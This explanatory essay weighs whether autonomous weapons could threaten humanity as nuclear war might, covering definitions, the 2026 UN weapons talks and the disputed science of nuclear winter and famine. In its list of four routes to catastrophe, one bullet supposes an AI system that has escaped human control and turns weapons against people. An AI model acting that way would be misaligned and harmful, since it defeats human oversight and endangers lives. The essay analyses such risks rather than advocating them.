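# Can autonomous weapons threaten human existence as nuclear weapons do?

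## Autonomous weapons and the meaning of existential risk

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human decision. Navies have used a few narrow kinds for decades. Cheap drones and better machine vision have since made broader kinds feasible, and governments have argued at the United Nations for more than ten years over whether to restrict them. Many supporters of restriction describe the weapons as a danger to all of humanity, as people have described nuclear weapons since 1945.

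Most people can say roughly how a nuclear war might end civilisation: cities burn, smoke blocks the sun, harvests fail, and people far from the fighting starve. Few could give a similar account for autonomous weapons, and those who warn about them seldom offer one. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), Pope Leo XIV and many advocacy groups have framed the issue as an "existential debate". The reason given for urgency is that the weapons may soon be too common to regulate easily. That is a good reason to hurry, but it has nothing to do with the end of civilisation. The Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), a statement by the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, is more specific: "Slaughterbots are killing innocent civilians and proliferating to bad actors." These are grave harms, but many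 ordinary weapons also kill civilians and spread to bad actors.

A press statement need not explain a mechanism in detail, and longer arguments exist. Weighing them requires defining "autonomous" and "existential", because each word has several quite different meanings.

### Degrees of autonomy

A United Nations group of governmental experts has spent years working on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). Its working draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covers a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. The word "select" matters because many weapons can find their own way to a target that a person has chosen. *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) traces "fire and forget" weapons, which need no guidance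 after launch, back to the sound-seeking torpedoes of the Second World War, and places weapons along a spectrum from automatic to autonomous. Three positions on that spectrum matter most for drones.

Remote-controlled weapons have the least autonomy. With the small first-person-view drones common in Ukraine, for example, a pilot watches through the drone's camera, picks a target and steers the drone into it.

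The next step is AI-guided final approach. The pilot still finds the target and marks it on the screen, but software flies the last stretch, so the attack can succeed even if jamming cuts the radio link. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law makes one such module, the TFL-1, which Ukrainian units use on small attack drones. Such a drone is not an autonomous weapon in the sense used here, because a person chose the target. The distinction is less clear if the software can lose one target and switch to another by itself.

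The highest level of autonomy is independent target selection. The clearest fielded example is the close-in weapon system, which is fairly old. It is a rapid-firing gun that serves as a warship's last defence against missiles. A crew member switches the system on, its radar picks out an incoming missile, and the gun fires without further approval because there is no time to ask. Maas and colleagues note that dozens of countries have used such guns for years. They are fully autonomous, but nobody thinks they could end civilisation, so any existential danger from autonomous weapons can't come from autonomy alone.

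As of late 2026, sources disagree about how far attack drones have moved up this scale. Activists told ABC News that drones able to strike independently had appeared in "some select instances" but were not in widespread use. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) describes the drones killing civilians in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza as semi-autonomous, with humans still in control, if very remotely. Tegmark's remark that slaughterbots are already killing civilians is hard to square with this unless "slaughterbots" includes weapons lower on the scale. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but much of it is about which weapons to count.

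### People, vehicles and other machines

What an autonomous weapon attacks matters as much as who chooses the target. The Future of Life Institute's longest statement of its case, the essay *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*, sorts these weapons into those that attack people, those that attack crewed vehicles and installations, and those that attack other autonomous weapons. The institute worries most about those that attack people. A weapon that attacks tanks is more likely to hit a legitimate military target, and even if someone builds a hundred thousand of them, the damage still falls mainly on an army.

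Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, draws nearly the same line. He wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people "whether by design or in practice" (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). The words "in practice" matter because a drone designed to look for lorries will also find lorries full of people.

Weapons that attack only machines can still be dangerous. The institute's essay gives the example of missile defence. A very effective automated defence against ballistic missiles need never kill anyone, yet it could upset the balance in which each nuclear power holds back because the other could retaliate. Which weapons matter therefore depends on the disaster being considered, since killing on a vast scale requires weapons that attack people, but a weapon that attacks only machines could start a nuclear crisis.

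### Mass destruction, global catastrophe, existential catastrophe

Writers on this subject use three terms for very bad outcomes, and the distances between them are enormous.

A weapon of mass destruction can kill very many people in one use, though the exact threshold is in dispute. In 1948 a United Nations commission defined the category as atomic, radioactive, and lethal chemical and biological weapons, plus any future weapon of comparable destructive effect. The Future of Life Institute prefers a functional test, which is mainly whether one person with very little support can use the weapon to directly cause many deaths. Rifles and tanks fail this test because killing more people with them takes more soldiers. The test is a sensible way to mark off a worrying class of weapons, but it concerns the ratio of deaths to the people needed to cause them and sets no minimum number of deaths beyond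 "many".

A global catastrophe is an event that causes deaths or damage on a world scale, but there is no agreed threshold for how much. Maas and colleagues cite an early proposal by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković, for whom 10,000 deaths might be too few, while 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of economic loss would be enough. Maas and colleagues set a lower threshold of one million deaths within a period of minutes to several years. They also require the deaths to fall across several regions of the world, so an attack that killed a million people in a single city would not qualify.

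In a 2002 paper, Bostrom defined existential risks as threats either to annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or to curtail its potential permanently and drastically. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Neither definition requires a minimum number of deaths. A war that killed half of humanity would not qualify if the survivors could rebuild, but a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow might qualify even if it killed comparatively few.

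An example from the institute's essay shows how far apart the first and last of these terms are. It imagines a "slaughterbot", in effect a tiny drone with a bullet and the electronics of a smartphone. If mass production brought the price down to 100 dollars and half the drones missed, each death would take two drones, or 200 dollars. Doubling that to pay for delivery gives 400 dollars per death, or 40 million dollars for 100,000 deaths. The institute reckons that the whole arsenal could plausibly fit in one 40-foot shipping container.

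If all of this is right, one person with such a container would have a weapon of mass destruction by the institute's test, and probably by anyone's. But 100,000 deaths is a tenth of the threshold that Maas and colleagues set for a global catastrophe, and a hundredth of the 10 million that Bostrom and Ćirković had in mind. It is roughly one in 80,000 people now alive. The harm also would not spread by itself, so the deaths would stop once the drones had flown, unless people responded in ways that caused more.

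The same goes for a single nuclear bomb. The essay cites an estimate of 200,000 deaths from a 100-kiloton strike on downtown San Francisco, which is horrifying but nowhere near extinction. People who fear that nuclear war could end civilisation are thinking of many bombs and their aftermath, above all nuclear winter, the global cooling that soot from burning cities could cause. Classing autonomous weapons as weapons of mass destruction therefore likens them to a single nuclear bomb rather than to nuclear war.

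### Direct causes and risk factors

A weapon might affect humanity's survival indirectly. Ord distinguishes existential risks from existential risk factors, which make an existential catastrophe more likely without directly causing it. Ord's leading example is war between great powers. Such a war might not itself destroy humanity's prospects, but it could lead to the use of weapons that would, and it would wreck the cooperation needed to protect against other dangers.

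Risk factors deserve attention because even a small increase in the chance of nuclear war can add many expected deaths. The institute's essay quotes estimates of between 0.5% and 20% for the chance of nuclear war between major powers over the next few decades, and suggests that a large one would kill between one and seven billion people in its first year. At the low end of both ranges, if autonomous weapons raised the chance of war by a tenth, from 0.5% to 0.55%, the expected number of deaths would rise by 500,000. That equals the deaths from five of the shipping containers described above, even if no autonomous weapon shot anyone. The result depends on the one-tenth increase, which the essay assumes only for illustration.

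The two kinds of claim need different evidence. Anyone who says that autonomous weapons could directly cause an existential catastrophe has to explain how the harm would reach nearly everyone or become permanent. Anyone who calls them a risk factor can point to an existing mechanism, usually nuclear war, but has to show that the weapons raise the odds of catastrophe enough to matter. Maas and colleagues judge that autonomous weapons are unlikely to be a global catastrophic risk by themselves in the near term, given production costs and how many can be made. They see significantly more potential for catastrophe where military AI meets nuclear weapons. Costs and production can change, so the first judgement could become outdated sooner than the second.

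### The November 2026 review conference

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The main forum for negotiating one is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) describes the convention as a 1980 framework for banning or limiting weapons that cause needless suffering or strike soldiers and civilians alike. The convention's five protocols contain the detailed rules, each covering one category of weapon, such as blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

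Hopes were fairly high in the autumn of 2026. On 4 September, according to a UN transcript, the expert group adopted by consensus a report that listed elements for a possible instrument but left open what kind it would be. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 on a new protocol. Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador, proposed a slower timetable, with a draft due by 2028. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

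The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and ran past its deadline into the early hours of Saturday the 21st. Russia held up the first day by objecting to the agenda. NPR reported that the United States then proposed five years of talks on nonbinding guidelines. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the last night. It appeared in the publication of Lex International, an advocacy group that wanted a treaty. At about two in the morning, the draft text was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

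The states adopted that weaker version. The expert group has 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate" an instrument, and Jurist, a legal news service, reports that the parties will decide only after the drafting whether it will be a binding protocol or a nonbinding framework. The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, called this a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross, which had wanted binding rules drafted within a year, regretted the result.

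The United States, Russia and Israel were the most prominent opponents of binding rules. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers the technology. Most other states wanted something firmer. Edwards reported that Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument before the conference. Halfway through the week, the coalition counted 98 that supported or were open to negotiating one. The larger figure exceeds the number of parties to the convention, so it must include some states with no say in the decision.

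The position of several American allies is less clear. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a summary of reporting by the Guardian, lists France and Germany among 50 states that called in October for a strict negotiating mandate. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), published fifteen days later and also based on the Guardian, reports that both resisted a binding law, along with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey. France and Germany may have changed their minds, or they may have wanted negotiations without being bound by the result.

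Very little of this argument concerned the survival of humanity. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the Red Cross, told NPR that leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm crosses a moral line, and that better technology cannot fix this. If Hinds is right, the objection applies even to a weapon that kills one person. The case for a treaty can therefore succeed even if autonomous weapons pose no threat to human existence, and its success would not help prove that they do.

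### Four proposed routes

People who do make the existential claim have proposed four routes from autonomous weapons to a catastrophe of that size.

- **Direct mass killing:** someone builds weapons that attack people in such numbers that the attacks themselves kill a large part of humanity.
- **Nuclear war:** autonomous weapons make war between nuclear powers more likely, or harder to stop once it starts, and the nuclear weapons do the rest.
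- **Permanent tyranny:** a ruler whose robot forces never refuse an order no longer depends on soldiers and police who might, and so can't be overthrown.
- **Uncontrolled AI:** an AI system that has escaped human control turns autonomous weapons against people.

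## How nuclear war is thought to threaten humanity

The fear that nuclear war could end humanity is much older than any explanation of how it would. The physicist Edward Teller wrote in 1947 that a war with greatly improved atomic weapons might "endanger the survival of man", a passage quoted at the start of Sagan's *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe* (1983). *Willful ignorance of the global impact of nuclear war* (Robock, Xia and Mian, 2026) quotes a memo written in 1958, after a nuclear war exercise, by Robert Cutler, an assistant to President Eisenhower. Cutler wrote that nobody knew what such a war would do to the weather, to crops or to human reproduction, and that it was possible that "life on the planet might be extinguished".

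For a nuclear war to threaten people everywhere, its harm has to spread from the cities under attack to countries that nobody has bombed, and neither man had an explanation for how that would happen. Radioactive fallout was the first proposed explanation, but since the 1980s the main one has been smoke.

### Fallout

Early war planners estimated how many people blast and fallout would kill, and little else. American planners still do this to a surprising extent. A 2024 report by the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, found that the Defense Department's models covered blast and some fallout, but no broader or longer-term effects (cited by Robock and colleagues).

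Fallout became famous after the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 1 March 1954. The bomb had a thousand times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, and about two and a half times what its designers had expected. Radioactive coral dust fell on inhabited islands more than 100 kilometres away and on a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, whose radio operator died later that year. In Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach* (1957), fallout from a war in the northern hemisphere drifts south and wipes out humanity, killing the last people in Australia.

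Real fallout is unlikely to do this, partly because its quantity depends on how high the bomb explodes. A bomb that explodes at or near the ground sucks up soil and rubble, and the radioactive material sticks to particles heavy enough to fall within about a day, mostly downwind. If the bomb explodes high enough, no debris from the surface reaches the fireball. The remaining particles are at most 20 micrometres in size, according to Hess (2020), *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan*, so they stay up longer and spread more thinly.

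The second reason is that fallout quickly becomes less radioactive. As a rule of thumb, its radiation drops tenfold for every sevenfold increase in the time since the explosion. After two days, the radiation is about a hundredth of what it was after one hour, and after two weeks, about a thousandth. People downwind of a ground burst may therefore die unless they can shelter for days or weeks, but fallout that takes weeks to cross an ocean has decayed and spread out by the time it arrives.

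Pugwash's *Stockholm workshop on Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), a report from an organisation of scientists concerned with disarmament, notes that Cold War nuclear tests spread radioactive material around the world, including plutonium that will stay hazardous for hundreds of thousands of years. A large war would add to this contamination and cause cancers in countries far from the fighting, though far too few to kill everyone.

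A "salted" bomb would produce longer-lasting fallout. The physicist Leo Szilard described the idea in 1950 as a warning. The bomb would be a hydrogen bomb surrounded by a material such as ordinary cobalt, some of which would turn into radioactive cobalt-60 in the explosion. Cobalt-60 takes more than five years to lose half its radioactivity. Its radiation would be weaker than that of ordinary fallout at first, but after two weeks it would have lost less than 1% of its strength, while ordinary fallout would have lost 99.9%. Cobalt-60 fallout could circle the world and still be dangerous when it landed, and it would remain dangerous after the food in most shelters ran out. The war in Shute's novel involves cobalt bombs. Existing arsenals rely on blast and heat, and there is no public evidence that any state has deployed a salted weapon.

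Fallout has received too little attention in recent work on the global effects of nuclear war. Congress commissioned a new National Academies study of these effects but did not include fallout in its terms of reference. Susan Solomon, an atmospheric chemist who helped write the study, considers this a major limitation (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026).

### The discovery of smoke

Before the 1980s, scientists studying how nuclear war would affect the climate mostly looked at dust. Atomic Archive's *Worldwide Effects of Nuclear War* reproduces an estimate that a 10,000-megaton war, with half the bombs exploding on the ground, would dig out about 25 billion cubic metres of earth and rock. That is roughly twice what Krakatoa blasted loose in 1883, after which people around the world noticed redder sunsets for several years. Researchers also worried about nitrogen oxides, which form in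 the fireball and destroy ozone.

In 1982 Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out that a nuclear war would set forests alight and fill the lower atmosphere with dark smoke. They did not say whether this would warm or cool the surface. A year later Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan argued that burning cities and industrial areas mattered more than burning forests. City smoke would contain a lot of soot and rise above the weather, and it could block enough sunlight to push temperatures on land below freezing, an effect known as nuclear winter. Soviet scientists using a different model reached a similar conclusion the same year.

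The early American calculation treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, with no oceans to hold heat. In 1986 the climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider published a reappraisal in *Foreign Affairs* using a three-dimensional model that included ocean heat and allowed rain to wash out some of the smoke. They found a milder and shorter cooling, more like a sudden autumn than a deep winter. They thought human extinction very improbable but still considered the cooling a problem, since even a moderate chill at the wrong time of year can ruin a harvest.

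Research then slowed. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* (Jehn, 2026), a submission to a United Nations panel, attributes this to funding cuts and the end of the Soviet Union. Alan Robock, Toon and others revived the subject in 2007 with modern climate models, and most figures now in circulation come from their group.

### From explosions to famine

The modern account has several steps, each of which depends on an estimated quantity. Both supporters and sceptics of this account have modelled a war in which India and Pakistan each explode fifty Hiroshima-sized bombs over the other's cities, so it is a useful example.

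Nine states have about 12,000 nuclear weapons between them. The threat from a nuclear war depends first on the number of weapons used, their yield and, above all, their targets. A bomb on a missile silo surrounded by fields produces much less smoke than one on a dense city.

The amount of material that burns is the area on fire multiplied by the fuel per square metre. Fire burned about 13 square kilometres of Hiroshima, so a hundred such fires would burn about 1,300 square kilometres. The most dangerous kind of fire is a firestorm, in which many fires merge and drive a single column of hot air upwards. Hess lists four conditions for a firestorm, based on the mass fires of the Second World War: a burning area of at least 1.3 square kilometres, half the buildings alight at the same time, little wind, and at least 40 kilograms of fuel per square metre. Hiroshima had a firestorm, but Nagasaki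 did not, probably because of its uneven terrain.

Only a small part of the fuel becomes soot. The usual figure for the India-Pakistan war is 5 million tonnes of soot in the upper atmosphere, or nearly 4 kilograms for every square metre burned. Toon's group put the fuel in the top fifty urban targets at between 126 and 945 kilograms per square metre. On those figures, between 0.4% and 3% of the fuel's mass has to reach the upper atmosphere as soot. The result depends heavily on what the buildings contain, because if the cities held only the 40 kilograms per square metre needed for a firestorm, the share would have to be nearly 10%.

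The height soot reaches matters as much as the quantity, because rain clears soot from the lower atmosphere in days or weeks, but it can stay for years in the stratosphere, the calm layer above the weather. Soot absorbs sunlight and heats the air around it, so a dark cloud near the top of the weather layer can lift itself higher. Scientists have watched this happen with smoke from Canadian forest fires in 2017 and Australian ones in 2019 and 2020, which rose into the stratosphere and spread widely. These fires are good evidence that smoke can lift itself this way, but weaker evidence for the quantities of soot expected from a nuclear war. The Australian fires put about 0.9 million tonnes of smoke into the stratosphere, of which only 2.5% was soot. That is less than a two-hundredth of the 5 million tonnes of soot in the India-Pakistan case.

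The effects of soot once it reaches the stratosphere are less controversial. In Robock's simulations, 5 million tonnes of soot cuts the sunlight reaching the world's cropland by 10 watts per square metre and cools the air there by up to 1.5°C. With 150 million tonnes, the usual figure for a war between the United States and Russia, sunlight falls by 130 watts per square metre and the air cools by up to 14.8°C. For comparison, the planet as a whole was about 5°C colder during the last ice age. The cooling from soot peaks within a year or two and takes more than a decade to fade.

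Crops would suffer from the combination of cold, darkness, drought and shorter growing seasons. The smallest of these wars would reduce the calories from major crops by about 7% over the first five years, more than any drop since global records began in 1961. Another group, using several crop models, put the loss at about 12% in the first year. After the largest war, the loss would be around 90% by the third or fourth year.

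The same soot heats the stratosphere and destroys ozone, which lets in more ultraviolet light. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates that even a war confined to India and Pakistan would cause thousands of skin cancer deaths in the United States, China and Russia over about a century. That is a tiny fraction of the projected deaths from hunger, so the argument that nuclear war threatens humanity depends almost entirely on famine.

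### How many people would starve

The best-known attempt to count them is a 2022 study by Lili Xia, Robock and colleagues. They put six amounts of soot into a climate model, then used the resulting weather in models of four crops (maize, rice, soybeans and spring wheat) and of ocean fisheries. They estimated how much food each country would have in the second year after the war, once its stored food had run out. The first five rows below show wars between India and Pakistan. The last shows a war between the United States, its allies and Russia, with strikes on China.

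| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons on cities | Yield of each (kilotons) | Direct deaths | People without food by the end of year two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 15 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 | 15 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 | 50 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 | 100 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 | 100 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 | 100 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

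In every row of the table, far more people die of hunger than from the bombs, and most of those who starve live in countries that nobody attacked. Robock, Xia and Mian now estimate about 6 billion famine deaths for the largest war, under similar assumptions.

Xia and colleagues assumed that all international food trade would stop because exporting countries would keep what they had. Within each country, they assumed that people would eat half the grain that now goes to livestock, and that the available food would go to as many people as it could keep alive, with none for the rest. They used population and farming data from 2010 and did not account for farmers switching crops or moving them to warmer places.

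The number of people who starve also depends heavily on what survivors are assumed to do in the same climate. For the war with 47 million tonnes of soot, the table shows 2.5 billion people without food. Xia and colleagues also calculated that there would be enough for everyone if people ate all the grain now fed to animals, wasted no food at home and shared it equally across the world. Nobody expects such perfect sharing after a nuclear war, but the result means that deaths at this level of soot would come mostly from the collapse of trade and cooperation, and only partly from the cold.

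Even if people shared food perfectly after the largest war, there would not be enough. Jehn points to later work suggesting that seaweed, relocated crops, greenhouses and protein grown in tanks could make up much of the shortfall and prevent many famine deaths, perhaps all of them. Jehn wrote with help from the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which exists to promote such foods. Jehn also describes the politics of getting these foods to people as almost completely unexplored, so it is uncertain whether a starving world would produce and distribute enough of them.

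The famine could also be worse than the table shows, because Xia and colleagues left out the loss of fuel, fertiliser, infrastructure and labour, as well as fallout and ultraviolet damage to crops. Jehn cites an estimate that shortages of fertiliser, pesticides and other supplies could cut production by up to 70%, partly on top of the losses from the climate. Another recent study found that the ground would freeze deeply enough to disrupt drinking water across large parts of the northern hemisphere.

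### How much soot would rise

All of these famine figures begin with soot already in the upper atmosphere. Whether it would get there is the main point in dispute.

The sharpest challenge comes from Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the first nuclear weapons. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, Reisner and colleagues (2018) modelled the same India-Pakistan war as Robock's group, using the same climate model. They simulated the fireball and the fire to estimate how much soot would form and how high it would rise, whereas Robock's group had started with 5 million tonnes at high altitude. The simulations produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, and nearly all of it stayed below 12 kilometres, where rain could reach it. The effect on global temperature was small and lasted no more than five years, and none of the runs produced a nuclear winter.

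As a check, they also put 5 million tonnes of soot directly into the upper part of the weather layer, as earlier researchers had done, and got much the same cooling. So the two groups mostly agree about what soot does once it is high up, but disagree about the fire that produces it.

Robock, Toon and a colleague, Charles Bardeen, replied in 2019 that Reisner's team had simulated the wrong fire. Hess sets out their objections. Reisner's team had used a suburb of Atlanta instead of a South Asian city. The suburb had less than a tenth of the fuel of any Indian or Pakistani target that Robock's group had considered, which was too little for a firestorm. The simulated air was dry and stable, which could have held the smoke down, and the model left out the heat that water vapour releases as it condenses in a rising plume. The simulation also covered only 40 minutes, whereas the fires at Hiroshima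 and Hamburg burned for hours.

Reisner and colleagues, in their *Reply to Comment by Robock et al* (2019), answered the point about fuel with new simulations. Raising the fuel load fourfold, to the firestorm threshold, only doubled the soot. Raising it to about 720 kilograms per square metre, well within the range that Toon's group had estimated for South Asian cities, multiplied the soot by about six. They attributed these limited increases to a shortage of oxygen, because a very intense fire uses up air faster than it can draw it in. They had also assumed that all the burned fuel turned to soot, which they thought overstated the amount of soot by a factor of 10 to 100. They conceded that they had not produced a firestorm, but argued that one was unlikely in cities built mostly of concrete, where collapsing buildings would bury much of the fuel. They agreed that the missing heat from condensation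 needed more research. Condensation could lift the soot higher, but the rain that comes with it could also wash more of it out.

The reply answers the complaint about fuel fairly well, but the one about the plume less well. A model without condensation cannot show how high real smoke would climb, and condensation helped carry the Canadian smoke of 2017 into the stratosphere. On the other side, nobody has measured how a modern concrete city burns after a nuclear explosion, and Hiroshima was largely wooden. Reisner told Eos, a science magazine, that the big question was "What is the actual fuel loading?", and there is still no good answer. Estimates of how burnable cities are, Jehn writes, range from "nuclear winter is impossible" to "nuclear winter is guaranteed".

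Both groups' work also has weaknesses unrelated to the physics. Los Alamos is a nuclear weapons laboratory, which is a potential conflict of interest, and it has not made its data and code easy to obtain, so outsiders cannot readily repeat its calculation. On the other side, a small number of researchers produced most of the alarming results, often from the same simulations, and papers that share simulations do not independently confirm one another.

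Other studies have found intermediate effects. In *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, Wagman and colleagues (2020) simulated individual smoke plumes with a weather model and used the resulting soot as input to a climate model. They found effects lasting about 4 years, compared with 8 to 15 in earlier studies.

Cheung, Kushner and colleagues (2025), in *Unexpected land-surface warming following a low-to-moderate forcing hypothetical nuclear war*, used a Canadian climate model that nobody had applied to nuclear war before. They simulated the release of between 12 and 24 million tonnes of soot over the United States and Russia. More than two-thirds of it never rose above about 15 kilometres and was gone within a year. The rest caused a long cooling, as earlier models had predicted, but it was modest. In years six to fifteen, the world was about 0.6°C colder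 with 24 million tonnes of soot and 0.2°C colder with 12. With the smallest amount, the surface unexpectedly warmed slightly in the first summer. Doubling the soot more than doubled the amount that rose above 15 kilometres, because a thicker cloud heats and lifts itself more strongly. It is therefore risky to scale results from a large war down to a small one, or the reverse.

The Canadian result has limits too. The model represents the stratosphere coarsely. It also became unstable with more than about 40 million tonnes of soot, so it cannot simulate the 150-million-tonne case. Cheung and colleagues simulated a war starting in January, when the northern sun is weak, while Xia's simulated wars start in May. Because sunlight lifts the soot, the date could explain part of the difference.

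Congress asked the National Academies to assess the environmental effects of nuclear war. Their report, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), came out on 25 June 2025, according to Ross (2025), whose article *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* is subtitled "Scientists Are Divided". The committee did no modelling of its own and did not say how likely a nuclear winter was. It traced the effects step by step, from weapons to society, and listed what remains unknown at each step. The uncertainty accumulates from one step to the next, and is relatively large for fires and smoke, where the data are poor, and for food and society, where the outcome depends on how people behave.

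The committee also questioned some of the war scenarios that researchers had chosen to study. Many older studies involved tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, far more than now exist. Some assumed that a country would fire its whole arsenal, when about half is more realistic. The largest war the committee proposed for future modelling has 2,000 warheads, less than half the 4,400 in Xia's worst case. Such a war would not necessarily produce half the soot, because the amount also depends heavily on the targets, but the estimate of more than 5 billion deaths assumes a very large war aimed at cities.

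Robock and colleagues read the Academies' report as support for the view that smoke injected into the stratosphere would trigger a nuclear winter. Reisner's team would largely accept that view, but they dispute how much smoke would reach the stratosphere. The committee itself recommended that several teams run the same cases through different models and compare the results, as climate scientists have long done for global warming. Nobody has yet done this for nuclear war, and according to Robock and colleagues, the main US federal agencies do not fund such work.

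In December 2024 the UN General Assembly created an independent panel to carry out a second review, covering the physical and social effects of nuclear war, including fallout. UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War* lists 21 experts and a 2027 deadline. The UN last attempted such a study in 1988. New India Abroad's *Indian-origin scientist joins UN panel to assess nuclear war impact* reports that the panel's members include Manvendra Dubey, an atmospheric scientist at Los Alamos, the laboratory that produced the main dissent.

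### Extinction or collapse

Suppose the pessimists are right about the soot. Would anyone survive?

*Earth in Flames* (2025), a book by Toon and Robock, compares the extinction of the dinosaurs with the possible extinction of humans in a nuclear war, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. However, the famine study that Robock worked on does not project extinction. In its worst case, 5.3 billion of 6.7 billion people have no food by the end of the second year, which leaves well over a billion who do. The study did not subtract the people the bombs had already killed, and it omitted the other harms described above, so the number of survivors might be much lower. But even if 99% of the people now alive died, about 80 million would remain.

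Survival would vary by country. In the largest war the United States would lose about 99% of its food calories, and India about two-thirds. Pugwash describes models in which staple crops in the Nordic countries fail almost completely for up to five years. Australia would do much better, because without trade wheat would supply almost half its people's calories, and in the simulations Australian wheat holds up or even improves. New Zealand would also suffer less than most countries. Both are far from the likely targets, and the surrounding ocean would reduce the cooling. Toby Ord has argued that it is hard to see why people there would not survive with much of their technology and many of their institutions intact.

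This is the best argument against extinction, but it has weaknesses. Australia and New Zealand import fuel, medicines and machinery that they could not easily replace. Hungry people would try to reach them by sea. The favourable result for Australia also depends heavily on one crop in one model. These are reasons to expect a miserable and much poorer society, but it is hard to see why any of them would kill every community, since people lived through the last ice age with stone tools.

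The argument that nuclear war would cause extinction has to rely on effects that the models leave out. Most of the climate simulations stop after 15 or 20 years. The National Academies' committee mentions that spreading ice and snow, which reflect sunlight, could bring on long-lasting ice age conditions. Disasters such as a famine, an epidemic and a second war could also compound one another in ways that no study has captured. These possibilities are worth taking seriously, but nobody has yet worked out how any of them would kill the last survivors.

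A collapse from which humanity never recovered would also be an existential catastrophe under Ord's definition, but there is even less evidence about how likely that is. Climate models can't show whether a few hundred million survivors would rebuild an industrial society, or what kind. People invented farming independently in several parts of the world, and the survivors would start with books, tools and scrap metal, which gives some reason for hope. But earlier generations have used up much of the coal and oil that was easiest to reach.

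No model traces the whole path from nuclear war to human extinction, so people have relied on judgement to estimate the risk. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war over the next century at about 1 in 1,000. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute had specialists and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting world events, debate their estimates. The median superforecaster gave a 4% chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and a 0.07% chance that they would cause extinction. The specialists' medians were higher, at 8% and 0.55%. Dividing one median by another is crude, but it suggests that superforecasters expected roughly one in fifty such catastrophes to cause extinction, and specialists about one in fifteen.

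## What a claim of existential threat has to explain

Researchers can argue productively about nuclear winter because the theory consists of steps they can dispute separately. The Los Alamos team could dispute how high the smoke would rise while accepting most of the later steps. A bare warning that a weapon threatens humanity has no such steps for a sceptic to check. Two frameworks from the study of global catastrophes help show what a fuller account needs, whatever the cause of the disaster.

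### Origin, scaling and endgame

Harmful events with some unprecedented feature happen all the time, yet almost none could end the species. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) attributes this to three defences. The first is prevention, as people tend to avoid or discourage activities that hurt them. The second is response, as people may cooperate to limit great harm when it happens anyway. If that fails too, humanity still has some resilience, because people live all over the planet, a few of them with years of stored food, and survivors might rebuild. An account of extinction therefore has to explain how the harm starts, grows to a global scale and reaches everyone, stages the paper calls origin, scaling and endgame.

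One of their examples is a terrorist group that releases an engineered virus. The origin is malicious, so the usual wish to avoid causing harm does not prevent it. The virus then scales by copying itself, and nobody has to decide to infect the next person. In the endgame, people carry it with them wherever they go. To kill everyone directly, it would have to reach disaster shelters, submarine crews and isolated peoples. A long incubation period would therefore make it more dangerous, because infected people could travel for weeks before anyone knew they were ill.

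Other disasters go through the same stages differently. An asteroid has a natural origin and does global damage as soon as it hits. Sometimes very large numbers of people cause harm without knowing it. Builders used asbestos widely before anyone realised it caused disease, and people burned fossil fuels on a large scale for decades before they understood the effect on the climate. Nuclear war scales by what Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call leverage, because a few people linked to a chain of command can set off enormous destruction in very few steps.

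Most accounts of extinction are least detailed about how the last survivors would die. A catastrophe might reach everyone in one of three ways: it is everywhere, like a toxin spread through the whole atmosphere; people carry it with them; or someone deliberately sets out to reach them all. Otherwise it has to cause extinction indirectly, by ruining the environment that survivors need or by destroying some ability without which they eventually die out. A disaster that killed 99.9999% of the people now alive would leave about 8,000, and an account of extinction would still have to explain how they died out.

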